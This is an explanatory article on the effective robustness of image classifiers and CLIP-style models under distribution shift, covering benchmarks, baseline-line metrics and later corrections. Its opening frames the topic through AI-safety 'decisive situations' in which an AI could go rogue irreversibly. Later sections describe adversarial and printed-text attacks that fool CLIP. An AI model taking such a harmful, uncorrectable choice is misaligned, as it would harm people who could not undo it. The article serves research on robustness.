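# Effective robustness of large pretrained models and what drives it

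## What is effective robustness, and how is it measured?

Effective robustness measures how well a machine-learning model handles data unlike its training data, after adjusting for the model's general performance. The term comes from research on image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. Interest grew when large models pretrained on web data began to score much higher than earlier models. Researchers still disagree about why they do.

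Effective robustness is measured because developers test a model in some conditions and people rely on it in others. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a kitchen robot that has to work in homes its makers never saw and satellite-image software that has to work on next year's images too. Developers can usually collect data from the new conditions and test again. In AI safety, an extreme case is a decisive situation, in which an AI system's harmful choice would succeed and nobody could undo it. Developers cannot stage such a situation as a trial run, so neither training nor testing ever samples one. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the resulting problem "generalization without room for mistakes". A related essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, uses the wider term "dangerous inputs" for any input that gives an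 AI an option to go rogue. A decisive situation is a dangerous input on which going rogue would succeed and be irreversible. Whether results on ordinary shifts bear on decisive situations can be judged only after seeing those results.

### Familiar data and shifted data

In this literature, a distribution is a source of examples together with how often it produces each kind. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Data from the same source as the training set are in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Developers usually test a model on ID data that they held back during training, and its accuracy is the share of those examples it gets right. High ID accuracy is good evidence only of how the model will perform on more examples from the same source.

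A natural shift occurs in unmodified real data, such as images from a different camera or country, or drawings instead of photographs. Researchers create a synthetic shift by altering existing data, for example with noise, blur, simulated fog, or tiny pixel changes computed to fool a classifier. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and exactly specified. Natural shifts are closer to the conditions in which models are used, but researchers can't specify exactly what has changed.

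Older image classifiers mostly learned from a single labelled dataset. Larger models first go through pretraining on broad data, and often then through fine-tuning on narrower data for a task or a manner of behaving. A pretrained model can also be used zero-shot, which means applying it to a task without training it on any examples from that task's dataset. The best-known example is CLIP, a method (and a set of models that OpenAI released in 2021) that learns to match images from the web with their captions. To classify images zero-shot, a user gives CLIP a short written description of each class and takes the class whose description best fits the image. By convention, the task's own dataset is still called "in-distribution" for such a model, even though the model never trained on it.

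### ImageNet and its shifted test sets

Most of the early evidence concerns ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to teapots, and about 1.2 million training images. A decade of competition on it left behind hundreds of models that anyone can download and compare. Several groups then built new test sets that keep ImageNet's classes, or some of them, and change the pictures:

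- ImageNetV2 is a repeat of the original. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, followed ImageNet's own collection procedure to gather 10,000 new images, and models still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy.
- ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs that paid workers took in their own homes, with the object's rotation, its background and the camera's viewpoint chosen at random. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*, report a 40–45% drop on the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet.
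- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes: paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys, sculptures. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, point out that ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept photographs only.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, has 50,000 black-and-white sketches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
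- ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because a common classifier, ResNet-50, got them wrong.

People's accuracy does not drop as much as models' on these shifted test sets. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which humans did about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set. ImageNet-A's creators estimate that their graduate students could label about 90% of its images correctly. The images are therefore still recognizable, and the models' drop in accuracy is largely due to the models themselves.

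ImageNetV2 is the most puzzling of the five, because its makers tried to change nothing. Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. The first, chance, is too small an effect, since with 10,000 images the 95% margin of error is about one point either way. The second was that ten years of tuning against one test set had fitted the models to its particular images. If so, the newest models, which come after the most tuning, should have gained least on the new images, but they gained most, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation is a real difference between the two sets of images, and the group could bring back the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest new images. The size of that difference is still open to argument. One later estimate, which corrects for a statistical bias in how the annotators selected images, puts the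 loss at 3.6%. The overall difficulty of the test set matters less for comparing models, because they are all tested on the same images.

### Why shifted accuracy misleads

A model's accuracy on shifted data reflects both its robustness and its accuracy on standard data, so comparing two models by that accuracy alone can mislead us about which is more robust. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second scores one point higher on the shifted test, but it started ten points ahead and lost nearly all of its lead.

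Comparing the size of the drops is better, but still imperfect. In the ImageNetV2 results, AlexNet, a network from 2012, went from 56.5% to 44.0%, a loss of 12.5 points. PNASNet, from 2018, went from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of 10.7. PNASNet's smaller loss fits the trend Recht and colleagues found across all the models, in which new accuracy was close to 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. On this trend, any improvement in ImageNet accuracy shrinks the drop a little. Crediting a model with robustness therefore requires knowing what drop to expect at its ImageNet accuracy.

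On many datasets, a model's ID accuracy closely predicts its shifted accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, ran 100,000 test evaluations, and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its ID accuracy. They list ten pairings of a familiar dataset with a shifted one, built on five training sets, where the points fall close to a straight line. The pairings cover small everyday pictures, ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and rendered household objects. They measure the fit with R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. R² is 0.996 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, based on 219 models, and 0.984 for satellite images tested on later years and on the worst-performing region. The fit is weakest for wildlife photographs, where the test images come from camera traps in new places. There, R² is 0.881 for pretrained models and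 0.536 for models trained from scratch.

On the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10, methods that predate deep learning, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fall on the same line as modern networks. So do models trained on as little as 1% of the images. More data of the same kind moves a model along the line, not above it. This pattern holds often enough to serve as a baseline, but it has exceptions. Models' results on tissue slides from a new hospital scatter widely, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the slope.

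The line is straightest on a stretched scale. On raw percentages it cannot hold everywhere, since the formula for ImageNetV2 would give any model below about 18% a negative accuracy. The usual fix is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% increases the odds of a correct prediction from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, which is a larger change on the logit scale than going from 50% to 60%. Miller and colleagues use the similar probit scale, which is based on the normal distribution instead of the odds.

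They also offer a toy model of where the line might come from. Picture the two classes of a yes-or-no task as two round clouds of points in a space of d dimensions, with a flat boundary halfway between them. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by a and their width σ by c, and it also moves their centres apart along a random direction by an amount s. The geometry then gives, for every flat boundary,

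probit(acc_OOD) = (a/c) · probit(acc_ID) + (s/(cσ)) · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the direction the classifier relies on and the random direction of the move. The first term is a straight line, the same for all classifiers. The second term is the departure from it. In a space of many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so cos θ is typically around 1/√d and the departure nearly vanishes.

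This argument assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the model's training data. If a model's pretraining data carried information about that direction, its cos θ need not be small and the model could sit above the line, as Miller and colleagues note. Real photographs do not form round clouds, and the toy model cannot be used to predict which real shifts will give a line. It does suggest that when a model sits above a line, we should look for something in its training that was relevant to that shift and that the baseline models lacked.

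### Effective and relative robustness

Effective robustness is the height of a model above the line. Taori and colleagues introduced it, and Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write out the version in common use. One takes a set of baseline models and fits a straight line to their accuracies on the logit scale, which fixes a slope w and an intercept b. The baseline function β turns any ID accuracy x into the shifted accuracy to expect:

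β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b)

Here expit is the logit run backwards, from log-odds to a percentage. The effective robustness ρ of a model f is what remains after subtracting that expectation:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

The definition of effective robustness includes a choice of baseline models. Taori and colleagues used 78 "standard" models, trained only on ImageNet and without special effort to make them robust. The choice of ID test set also matters, especially when the models were trained on different data. Measuring acc_OOD requires a labelled sample of the shifted data, so nobody can compute ρ for a decisive situation.

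Suppose, for illustration, that w = 1 and b = −0.566. With a slope of 1, the baseline multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(−0.566), or about 0.57. A model at 75% on familiar data has odds of 3 to 1, which become 1.7 to 1, so β(75%) = 63%. A model at 85% has odds of 5.7 to 1, which become 3.2 to 1, so β(85%) = 76%. If the 75% model actually scores 69% on the shifted data, its ρ is 69 − 63 = 6 points. If the 85% model scores 76%, its ρ is about zero, although it is more accurate on both tests. In the hypothetical pair from Taori and colleagues, the model that fell from 80% to 75% would have a ρ of about +6 points on this invented baseline, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% would have a ρ of about −8.

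A model with positive ρ can still lose accuracy under the shift. The 75% model in the example loses 6 points, while the baseline loses 12. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives roughly these losses on ImageNetV2 for CLIP and for most ImageNet models, respectively. A model with no loss would lie on the diagonal where the two accuracies are equal.

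Nor does a positive ρ mean that anybody should want the model. Suppose an engineer had produced the 75% model by modifying the 85% one. The change would have raised ρ by 6 points and made the classifier worse on familiar and shifted data alike. Taori and colleagues therefore added a second measure, relative robustness, for judging an intervention. If f′ is the model f after the intervention, then

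τ(f′) = acc_OOD(f′) − acc_OOD(f)

In the engineer's case, τ is 69 − 76 = −7 points. But τ alone is misleading in the opposite direction. Replacing an ordinary model at 75% with an ordinary model at 85% gives a τ of 13 points on the invented baseline, entirely because general accuracy is better. A useful intervention has to raise both effective robustness and τ.

ρ and τ can conflict in practice. In a video test by Taori and colleagues, ID accuracy is measured on single frames, and shifted accuracy on the worst of up to 20 neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to a person. Models with adversarial training, meaning they were trained on images altered to fool them, had an average ρ of 6.7 points on this test. Among those built on ResNet-50, which can be compared with the same model without adversarial training, the average ρ was 4.3 and the average τ was −8.5. On average, these ResNet-50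 models were more accurate on the worst frames than their ID accuracy would predict, but less accurate on them than a standard ResNet-50.

Hendrycks and colleagues got a better result on ImageNet-R by training a ResNet-50 on heavily distorted copies of its training photographs. The model's error rate on renditions fell from 63.9% to 53.2%, a relative robustness (τ) of 10.7 points, while its error rate on ordinary photographs of the same classes rose only from 7.9% to 8.0%. Taori and colleagues put the model's effective robustness (ρ) at 10.2.

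The two groups drew different lessons about synthetic shifts. Among models outside their baseline, Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to noise, blur and similar corruptions correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (r = 0.24), and that robustness to adversarial alterations did not correlate with it (r = −0.05). They concluded that synthetic tests are a poor substitute for natural ones. Hendrycks and colleagues took their ImageNet-R result as evidence that synthetic distortions can help with a natural shift. Both can be right because natural shifts differ so much from one another. When Hendrycks and colleagues used several kinds of distortion to train models on photographs of North American shop fronts, then tested them on photographs of French shop fronts, error rates roughly doubled whichever kind they used. Each value of ρ applies to one pairing of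 familiar and shifted data, so a model with a high ρ on drawings may have a ρ of zero on street photographs from another country.

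## How much did large pretrained vision models narrow the gap?

Before CLIP, almost nothing researchers tried gave image classifiers effective robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues documented this in 2020 by testing 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, for about a billion predictions in all. The models included 78 standard ones that define the baseline, 86 that used a technique meant to add robustness, such as adversarial training or training on distorted images, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet.

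Apart from the gains on neighbouring video frames and renditions described above, the robustness techniques left models close to the baseline. Extra data helped on more of the shifts, but only a little. The largest gains came from a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, with a ρ of 2.1 points, and several models pretrained on a billion Instagram images, with a ρ of 1.5. EfficientNet-L2, trained partly on 300 million images from a Google collection, had a ρ of 1.1, since it lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 and the baseline predicted a loss of 8.6. A large dataset did not guarantee even a small gain, as a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images had a ρ of −0.23.

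ImageNet-R, which consists of renditions, was an exception. One model trained on extra data reached a ρ of 29.1 points on it, though other models with extra data gained much less. So even in 2020, the benefit of more data varied widely across shifts.

### How CLIP classifies an image

Larger and more consistent gains came with CLIP. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. To cover many subjects, they looked for text containing any of 500,000 search terms, drawn largely from common words and article names in English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 image-text pairs per term.

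CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. CLIP is trained on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. Training adjusts both networks so that the vectors of an image and its own text point in similar directions, while those of mismatched images and texts point in different ones. In effect, CLIP learns to pick out the right caption for each image from all the captions in the batch.

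Zero-shot classification reuses this ability:

1. The user puts each class name into a short sentence, such as "a photo of a teapot".
2. The text network turns the sentence for each class k into a vector T_k.
3. The image network turns the image into a vector I.
4. The program computes the cosine of the angle between I and each T_k, which is higher the more closely the two directions agree.
5. It converts the cosines into probabilities and chooses the class with the highest one.

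The last step uses the formula

p(k) = exp(s · cos(I, T_k)) / Σ_j exp(s · cos(I, T_j))

where s is a scaling factor that CLIP learned in training and the sum runs over all the classes.

The wording of the sentences affects accuracy. ImageNet has one class for the machine called a crane and another for the bird, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Putting "a photo of a" before the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and combining 80 sentence patterns added another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, about the same as the original ResNet-50, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training images. An earlier zero-shot system had reached 11.5%.

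### CLIP's results on seven natural shifts

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the five shifted test sets described earlier and on two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB. They defined the robustness gap as a model's accuracy on ImageNet minus its average accuracy on the shifted sets, counting only the ImageNet classes that each shifted set covers. Every zero-shot CLIP model was well above the baseline, and CLIP shrank the gap by up to 75%.

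A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet is a convenient comparison because its ImageNet accuracy is also 76.2%. Since the two models match on ImageNet, the difference between their scores on the shifted datasets is close to CLIP's effective robustness. The ResNet-101 scores below come from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), and the others come from Radford and colleagues. The last column gives the better of two leading earlier models, EfficientNet-L2 and a ResNeXt pretrained on Instagram images. All figures are percentages, except the differences, which are in percentage points.

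| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference | Better earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 | 88.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 | 80.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 | 68.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 | 59.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.2 | +74.5 | 84.9 |
| ImageNet-Vid | 62.8 | 92.3 | +29.5 | 85.1 |
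| YouTube-BB | 53.1 | 91.9 | +38.8 | 65.6 |

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, by Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, summarizes CLIP's effective robustness as gains of 6, 51, 40, 35 and 74 points, which match the first five shifted sets in the table. CLIP scores higher on some shifted sets than on ImageNet because those sets have fewer classes to confuse.

CLIP's advantage looks smaller in the last column. CLIP had the highest accuracy on five of the seven shifts, but it led the Instagram model by only 1.1 points on sketches and was 10 points behind EfficientNet-L2 on ImageNetV2. Both earlier models were at least 10 points more accurate than CLIP on ImageNet. CLIP's effective robustness is so large partly because its ImageNet accuracy was unremarkable for 2021. Much of this effective robustness disappears when CLIP is trained further on ImageNet.

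Google researchers soon built two more models of the same kind, ALIGN and BASIC, trained on larger collections of web images and text. Both also scored well above the ImageNet baseline on natural shifts, so the result was not unique to OpenAI's data.

### Why the gains differ so much

CLIP beats the ResNet-101 by 6 points on ImageNetV2 and by 74 on ImageNet-A, but the ratio of these gains doesn't measure how much better CLIP handles the second shift. The ResNet-101 loses only 12 points on ImageNetV2, which leaves little room for improvement.

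The ResNet-101 score on ImageNet-A is artificially low because the test consists of images that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is a deeper version of that model with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Its 2.7% is not far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. Taori and colleagues found that models no better than a ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each further point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. EfficientNet-L2 reached 84.9% without training on captions. Most of the 74 points therefore probably reflect how the test's creators chose the images.

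The gain on renditions probably has a different source. Radford and colleagues attribute it to the large amount of creative content in CLIP's training data, and note that models pretrained on Instagram images behave similarly. A model trained only on ImageNet's photographs has little chance to learn what a cartoon or an embroidery of a dog looks like. This could also explain the gain on sketches.

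For the video sets, much of the gain comes from the class names. YouTube-BB has broad categories such as "person", which ImageNet lacks. To score an ImageNet model, Taori and colleagues had to count its predictions of "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". CLIP can use "person" as a class name directly. Giving CLIP each test set's own class names raised its average effective robustness by 5 points, with nearly all of the gain on a few sets. This flexibility is useful, but it does not make CLIP's recognition of images more reliable.

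The result on ObjectNet is harder to explain, because using ObjectNet's own class names added only 2.3 points. Web photographs may show household objects from more angles and in more places than ImageNet does, but the two models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to confirm this explanation.

### Synthetic distortions and attacks

CLIP's advantage on natural shifts largely disappears when researchers alter the images artificially. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with standard ImageNet models of the same architecture on three synthetic test sets and under 11 kinds of attack. CLIP's accuracy was 11.8 points lower on average, but these CLIP models were also 14 to 17 points less accurate on ImageNet, so a gap of that size does not indicate unusual fragility. Wang and colleagues describe the two groups' effective robustness as comparable.

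Some attacks did hurt CLIP's ResNet-101 more than the standard one. In one, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and searches for tiny pixel changes that cause an error. The standard model kept 59.8% accuracy and the CLIP model 35.8%. Their 14-point difference on ImageNet can't fully account for this 24-point gap. Against the strongest attacks that use full knowledge of the network, the accuracy of both models fell to zero.

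CLIP is also vulnerable to written words. Wang and colleagues printed the name of a wrong class at eight places on each ImageNet image. The standard ResNet-101 still classified 69.7% of the images correctly, while the CLIP version classified 25.3% correctly and chose the printed class 37.8% of the time. Models trained only to name ImageNet objects almost never chose the printed class. CLIP's broad pretraining on web data had taught it to read printed text, though it reads handwritten digits poorly, and this ability allowed the printed names to mislead it.

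More recent models do much better on synthetic distortions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that the usual noise and blur tests are no longer new to models trained on web images, which often contain such distortions. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 models on 16 broad categories. They also showed each image to people for 2.5 seconds, testing 19 in total. On three distortions the best models roughly matched the best person, and on the other three the models did far better.

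High scores were far from universal. One large model, pretrained like CLIP and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, fell from 99.8% accuracy on clean images to 88.2% when a checkerboard of light and dark squares covered them, and to 24.6% with stickers. Training it on the distortions raised the sticker score to 67.4%, so the images still held enough information to identify many of the objects. Li and colleagues' results show that the best models can now cope with some very odd inputs. The results do not measure effective robustness, because the comparison used raw accuracy without adjusting for performance on clean images.

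### Vision-language models in 2026

Many current vision-language models combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about pictures. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models with downloadable weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters, using images altered in 133 ways. Their main results cover nine of the models, which answered 85% to 91% of questions correctly on unaltered images from MMBench, a general test of visual understanding.

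Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of mild alterations lowered the score by no more than one point, but the worst alteration for each model lowered it by 26 to 34. The size of the drop had little to do with how bad the image looked to a person. A mild frosted-glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, severe darkening by only 1.6, and turning the image upside down by 10.3. Saxena and colleagues suspect this is because these networks cut an image into small patches, which warping and resampling disturb, while a change in brightness leaves their layout intact.

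On MMMU-Pro, which requires expert knowledge and reasoning, the worst drops were smaller, between 6 and 15 points. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears, because the models were answering many questions from the text alone. Removing the image lowered accuracy by only about 12 points, against 47 on MMBench. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) adds that such tests mainly strain perception and reveal less about whether the reasoning is reliable.

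Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 models in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* and found that newer image networks have improved on CLIP. SigLIP 2, a more recent family trained on images and text, did best in nearly all of their classification tests. CLIP scored 38.25% on a set of computer-generated animal pictures with odd details, such as green dogs wearing clothes in fog. Jia and colleagues had searched for descriptions whose pictures a classifier got wrong, so that low score, like those on ImageNet-A, partly reflects how the pictures were selected. They also tested versions of CLIP with extra training against pixel attacks. These scored 34.2% on ImageNet-A, below ordinary CLIP, so protection against one kind of change had again reduced accuracy on another.

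Even the ordinary ImageNet score is less reliable than the early comparisons assumed. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled the test images for 625 classes, allowing several correct answers where a picture shows several objects. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 76.4% to 82.4%, and that of the largest SigLIP 2 model rose from 84.1% to 87.1%. EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at 90%. The old labels understate the ordinary accuracy of models that never learned ImageNet's labelling patterns. An ImageNet score that is too low makes a model's effective robustness look larger than it is, unless the shifted test set has similar labelling errors.

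## Does the gain depend on which test set counts as familiar?

The gain depends largely on which test set counts as familiar. An ImageNet score can understate CLIP's ordinary accuracy, partly because of labelling errors. A more basic reason is that CLIP was never trained on ImageNet, so ImageNet is already a somewhat unfamiliar test for it. Shi and colleagues argue that ImageNet accuracy is an in-distribution (ID) accuracy only for models trained on ImageNet.

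### The same models, ranked two ways

Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP-style models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million Flickr photographs with accompanying text. YFCC has no class labels, so to build a familiar test set for the YFCC models, they matched the photographs' tags to ImageNet's class names, kept only photographs that matched exactly one class, and held out 50 for each of 451 classes. They used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set for both groups.

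Each group's results fell close to a straight line. With ImageNet accuracy as the reference, the YFCC models' line was higher almost everywhere, so these models looked more robust. With YFCC accuracy as the reference, the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher. Both comparisons used the same ImageNetV2 scores.

The contradiction arises because a model tends to score lower on a reference test that doesn't match its training data. The baseline then predicts a lower accuracy for that model on the shifted test, which makes its effective robustness ρ larger. Whichever group of models was not trained on the reference data has this advantage.

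### Predicting from two accuracies

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to use both references at once. If x is a model's accuracy on one familiar test set and y its accuracy on the other, the expected shifted accuracy is

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b)

On the logit scale this is a plane instead of a line, and ρ is a model's height above it.

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and b is −0.35. A model with 75% accuracy on ImageNet and 40% on YFCC has log-odds of 1.10 and −0.41. Half their sum is 0.35, and adding b gives 0, so the expected accuracy on the shifted test set is 50%. A model with the two accuracies swapped has the same expected accuracy. If both models score 50%, both have a ρ of zero, although compared with ImageNet alone, the first model loses 25 points and the second gains 10.

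Fitting a plane requires models with many different combinations of the two accuracies, so Shi and colleagues trained models on 5% to 50% of each dataset and on mixtures of two datasets. They compared ImageNet with the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 (148 models), with YFCC (103 models), and with 15 million image-text pairs from LAION, an open web collection (107 models). The table gives the average ρ, in percentage points, of the group that had looked more robust. R² is calculated over all the models in a comparison.

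| Models | Shifted test | ρ, one reference | ρ, two references | R², one reference | R², two references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10.2 | 3.91 | 0.56 | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| YFCC | ImageNet-R | 3.44 | 1.07 | 0.879 | 0.965 |
| YFCC | ObjectNet | 3.32 | 1.27 | 0.903 | 0.936 |
| LAION | ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| LAION | ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
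| LAION | ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

The single reference is CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-10.2, a later remake of CIFAR-10's test set, and ImageNet for the other rows. Averaged over four shifted tests (those in the table plus ImageNetV2), adding a second reference lowers the YFCC models' ρ from 2.59 to 0.77 points and the LAION models' from 5.96 to zero. The original gap between these models and the ImageNet models was wider than their ρ values alone, because Shi and colleagues fitted one baseline to all the models in a comparison. In the LAION comparison, the ImageNet models averaged −5.05 with one reference, 11 points below the LAION models, but the two groups' averages are almost identical with two references.

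Some of this improvement is automatic, since adding a second predictor never worsens a least-squares fit on the models used to make it. A better check uses models left out of the fit. Shi and colleagues downloaded CLIP models that the OpenCLIP project had trained on 400 million LAION pairs. With the second predictor, their average ρ fell from 22.59 to 1.30 points. It fell from 38.92 to −1.31 on sketches and from 39.80 to 7.49 on renditions. The plane explains most of the gain even for these models, but about a fifth of the gain on renditions remains.

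A ρ of zero on this measure means that a model's shifted accuracy is about what its accuracies on ImageNet and on web images would predict. Web data may still have helped. If the LAION test images include some drawings, LAION accuracy already measures some skill with drawings, and correcting for it removes part of the benefit of web data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that tests like ImageNet-R may no longer be unfamiliar to models pretrained on the web.

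The method also requires knowing what data every model was trained on. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so nobody can build a matching test set for the original models or use two reference test sets to recompute their large gains on sketches, household objects and renditions. The OpenCLIP results suggest that most of the gain on sketches and renditions would disappear too, but this is an inference from similar models.

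### What the correction means for users

CLIP labels many more renditions correctly than a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy, whichever test set is the reference. The choice of reference therefore doesn't matter to someone who wants to sort drawings and can test both models on them, and that person doesn't need ρ.

The correction matters when a user has to predict how a model will do on images nobody has tested it on. Shi and colleagues' results favour the view that CLIP's advantage comes from familiarity with web images rather than a general resistance to distribution shift. If so, we should expect the advantage mainly where new images resemble something common on the web, not on almost any new shift. A more direct test would use a shift where patterns learned from web images are likely to produce wrong predictions.

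### Animals on unusual backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built such a test, CounterAnimal, in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. A spurious feature is a cue that goes with the right answer in training but does not determine it, such as the snow behind a polar bear. CounterAnimal probes cues that CLIP relies on, whereas most ImageNet-based tests probe those that ImageNet models rely on.

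The researchers collected 300 to 800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled each background by hand. They ran a CLIP model trained on LAION and kept the animals for which its accuracy changed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the "hard" group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees.

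Over the whole test, that model's accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. This drop is inflated because the test photographs were selected using the model's own errors. Models that had no role in the selection give a fairer comparison. The table pairs each of four such models with the ImageNet model closest to it in accuracy on the easy photographs. The ViT models are vision transformers, a common type of image network, and ViT-L is larger than ViT-B.

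| CLIP model (training data) | Easy | Hard | ImageNet model | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (OpenAI) | 73.1 | 56.6 | VGG-11 | 73.4 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 82.2 | 66.3 | ResNet-101 | 81.8 | 68.2 |
| ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.4 | 70.3 | ViT-B/16 | 85.0 | 75.0 |
| ViT-L/14 (DataComp) | 89.3 | 79.9 | ConvNeXt-L | 89.1 | 81.5 |

When accuracy on the easy photographs is similar, CLIP models score from about half a point higher to about five points lower than ImageNet models on the hard ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to these cues. The difference is modest, but it contrasts sharply with CLIP's 51-point lead on renditions.

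The way its photographs were selected still limits what CounterAnimal can show. Other CLIP models trained on similar web data probably share some of the weaknesses of the one used to select the photographs, just as a ResNet-101 shares many of those of the ResNet-50 used to build ImageNet-A. Each test is hard for the family of models whose errors shaped it, so neither can show which family relies more on shortcuts overall. Outside CounterAnimal, *From What to How* (2025) reports that CLIP resists spurious correlations better than simple linear classifiers do, but copes worse with ambiguous class names and with text in images.

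Later work also questions whether the backgrounds cause the errors. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) applied a method that isolates the animal from its surroundings, and the gaps for two strong CLIP models stayed at around 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the drops mainly to changes in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species. A vulture in a tree differs from one in flight in more than its background, and labelling photographs by background does not separate out the other differences. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has natural weak spots, but weaker evidence about what they are.

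### When the line fails or reverses

Both versions of ρ assume that accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on shifted data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) show that accuracy on shifted data can also fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. They used Camelyon17, the collection of tissue slides on which models' results for a new hospital vary widely. They took ten copies of one network, pretrained with different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within most copies, more training slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one.

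The pattern became clearer when Teney and colleagues trained 24 last layers at a time with a penalty for relying on the same features. As accuracy on familiar data increased across these models, accuracy on the new hospital first rose and then fell. Earlier studies could easily have missed this trend, which vanished when the team kept only models trained for ten passes and pooled all the copies in one plot. The points then formed a vertical band. The team also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

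They propose reliance on spurious features as the mechanism. If a background appears with one class in training and another class later, a model that uses the background gains accuracy on familiar data and loses it on shifted data. They prove that, in a simple linear model, adding a feature lowers the familiar error and raises the shifted error when the feature's relation to the answer changes enough. They expect the straight line under mild shifts such as ImageNetV2 and inversions under severe ones, because larger shifts make more features misleading. An inverted baseline would also make ρ a strange measure, because a model could increase its ρ by becoming more accurate on familiar data while its shifted accuracy stayed the same.

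Sanyal and colleagues propose wrong labels as another cause of inversion. A model can't fit a mislabelled example using features that indicate the true class, so it must memorize it using irrelevant ones. This does little harm on familiar data, but when a shift alters the irrelevant features, their small effects can add up and change the model's answer.

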